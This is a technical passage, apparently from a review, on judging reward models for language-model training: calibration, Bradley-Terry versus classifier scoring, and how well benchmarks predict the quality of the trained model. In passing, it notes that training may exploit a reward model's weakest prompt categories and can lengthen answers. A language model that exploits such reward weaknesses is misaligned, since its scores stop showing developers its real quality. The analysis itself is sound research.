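Rescaling can also make a reward model look better calibrated than it is. *WildReward* reports an error under 3%, but its developers first used half the test pairs to fit

confidence = σ(a × score difference + b)

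and then measured calibration on the other half. If the original score differences were three times too large, setting a to one-third would hide the problem. The result shows that the score differences contain good information about confidence, not that the raw differences are the right size for training.

These results also measure something different from what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. On a benchmark with known right answers, a prediction of 90% should mean that the reward model is right nine times in ten, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model of votes it should mean that nine in ten raters prefer the answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) aims to give model judges' predictions the second meaning. One of its methods trains the judge to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer, which requires several annotators' judgments of each pair.

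The Brier scores in Frick and colleagues' benchmark probably describe predictions about which of two language models ranks higher. They can't be a calibration check on single votes. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so every wrong prediction adds at least 0.25 before averaging. The lowest score in their table is 0.04, for a model judge that disagrees with 34% of the votes. On single votes, its score would be at least 0.086.

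A reward model can be perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every group. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance that raters will prefer a particular answer in each of 1,000 coding pairs and 1,000 personal-advice pairs. Raters choose that answer 90% of the time for coding and 50% of the time for advice. The overall rate matches the prediction, but the model's score gaps are too small for coding, and it scores the advice answers differently when raters show no overall preference between them. The same could happen with two groups of raters judging the same pairs. Checking calibration separately by topic and rater group would reveal both errors.

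A calibration check can miss cycles. In the two-to-one cycle described earlier, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split on every pair. If the order of the answers in each pair is random, the first answer wins 50% of the time, so the calibration error is zero even though every prediction is 17 percentage points off.

The Ties category of RewardBench 2, with questions such as "name a color of the rainbow", also checks the gaps between scores. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and gets a higher result if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers. In Malik and colleagues' results, two reward models with similar overall scores, 75.5 and 76.1, got 67.4 and 88.3 on Ties. But multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would leave its Ties result unchanged, so this check compares gaps with one another but doesn't test whether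 they are the right size.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, test the claim that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Instead of a Bradley-Terry model, they use an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

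Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts. Existing reward models took the place of human annotators. The chance of a correct label rose with the difference between the two answers' true scores, and the researchers varied the noise so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They then had each newly trained reward model pick the best of 500 answers and checked its choice against the true scores. The classifier usually did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, where Bradley-Terry did better.

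The classifier did better even though the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with one score per answer and no lasting differences between raters. So a scaling model can describe choices correctly and still not be the best way to train a network on noisy data. But the experiments don't test how well either method works when preferences are cyclic, depend on several dimensions or conflict between raters.

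Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the two answers to one prompt were similar. Comparisons across prompts by human raters could give all prompts a common zero point, which ordinary reward data lack. But they would be much stranger to make, since a rater might have to choose between a poem and medical advice. The simulated annotators avoided this difficulty because they only compared two numbers.

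Picking the best of 500 answers uses only their order, so the test couldn't have revealed any harm from wrong score gaps. Training a language model to increase its average reward does use the gaps. Suppose users often make ambiguous requests, and the language model can either guess what they mean or ask. A right guess is worth 3, a wrong guess 0 and a question 1. If half the guesses are right, guessing averages 1.5, which is better than asking. Suppose a reward model instead scores these responses 1.2, 0 and 1. The order is correct, but guessing averages only 0.6, so training would teach the language model to ask. Picking the best of several responses would select the right guess with either set of scores.

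*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also criticizes counting correct rankings, because some ranking errors do more damage than others in this kind of training, and some are harmless or even helpful. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that account for this difference in harm. These usually predict the trained language model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

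If the gaps between scores matter, developers could ask annotators how much better one answer is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" from the score difference. The model learns how large a difference each label requires, whereas earlier methods set these values by hand. On held-out data, its predictions were within one level of the annotator's label about 85% of the time. Always predicting a tie would be within one level for about 55% of the HelpSteer2 labels. The score differences then reflect how strongly annotators express a preference, not how many people share it. The contrast between the two companies' annotators in HelpSteer3 suggests that this strength may also depend on who does the labelling.

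### Predicting the trained model's quality

Developers can also judge a reward model by the language model it is used to train. In 2024, Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama, but the differences were within the margin of error.

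Accuracy on human votes predicted these results best. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues emphasised each reward model's weakest prompt categories, perhaps because training exploits those weaknesses. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, even before allowing for the number of measures they tried. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper accompanying *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, also reports that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models when used in training.

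How well a reward model ranked whole language models predicted almost nothing. One Skywork reward model agreed with 56.6% of votes on hard prompts, while a baseline that apparently just favours longer answers agreed with 59.8%. Yet the Skywork model's ranking of 20 language models correlated at 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Small advantages add up over thousands of answers, so a reward model can rank language models well and still give poor guidance on single answers.

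Frick and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization, which uses the chosen and rejected answers but not their scores. Their results therefore support accuracy as a guide for that method, but they did not test whether score gaps matter when a developer trains on average reward.

Malik and colleagues find that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results from picking the best of several answers. The scores also help predict the results of PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that InstructGPT used. But Malik and colleagues warn that performance can fall sharply if the reward model and the language model come from different families of base model, so the top reward model on a leaderboard may not be the best choice.

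Two of the reward models that Liu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning illustrate how much a benchmark can miss:

| Measure | Older Skywork model (Gemma 27B) | Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Accuracy on Arena votes | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 49.0 | 50.2 |

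The two reward models scored almost the same on both versions of RewardBench, but training with the newer one produced better language models, as its accuracy on human votes would suggest. This is only one comparison, and the trained language models' scores come from benchmarks that use models as judges.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better language model. Training with its smaller, 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the language model's answers longer. With the largest, at 72 billion parameters, answer length stayed much more stable. Pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of answers can miss this problem because the language model's answers change during training.

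Some newer benchmarks report better predictions, though the amount of evidence varies. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3 data, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated only 0.37 with the trained language models' performance, while a score that also took the reasons into account reached 0.95. Part of this difference may arise because the reward models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with performance.

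*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-several results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two other personalised benchmarks. All of its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which is what a comparison of six reward models would produce. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the highest of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

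A developer could test directly how much score gaps matter by training two language models with the same reward model, but compressing the highest scores for one of them. The answers would stay in the same order, so every accuracy figure would be unchanged. If the two language models differed by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the score gaps would be the cause.
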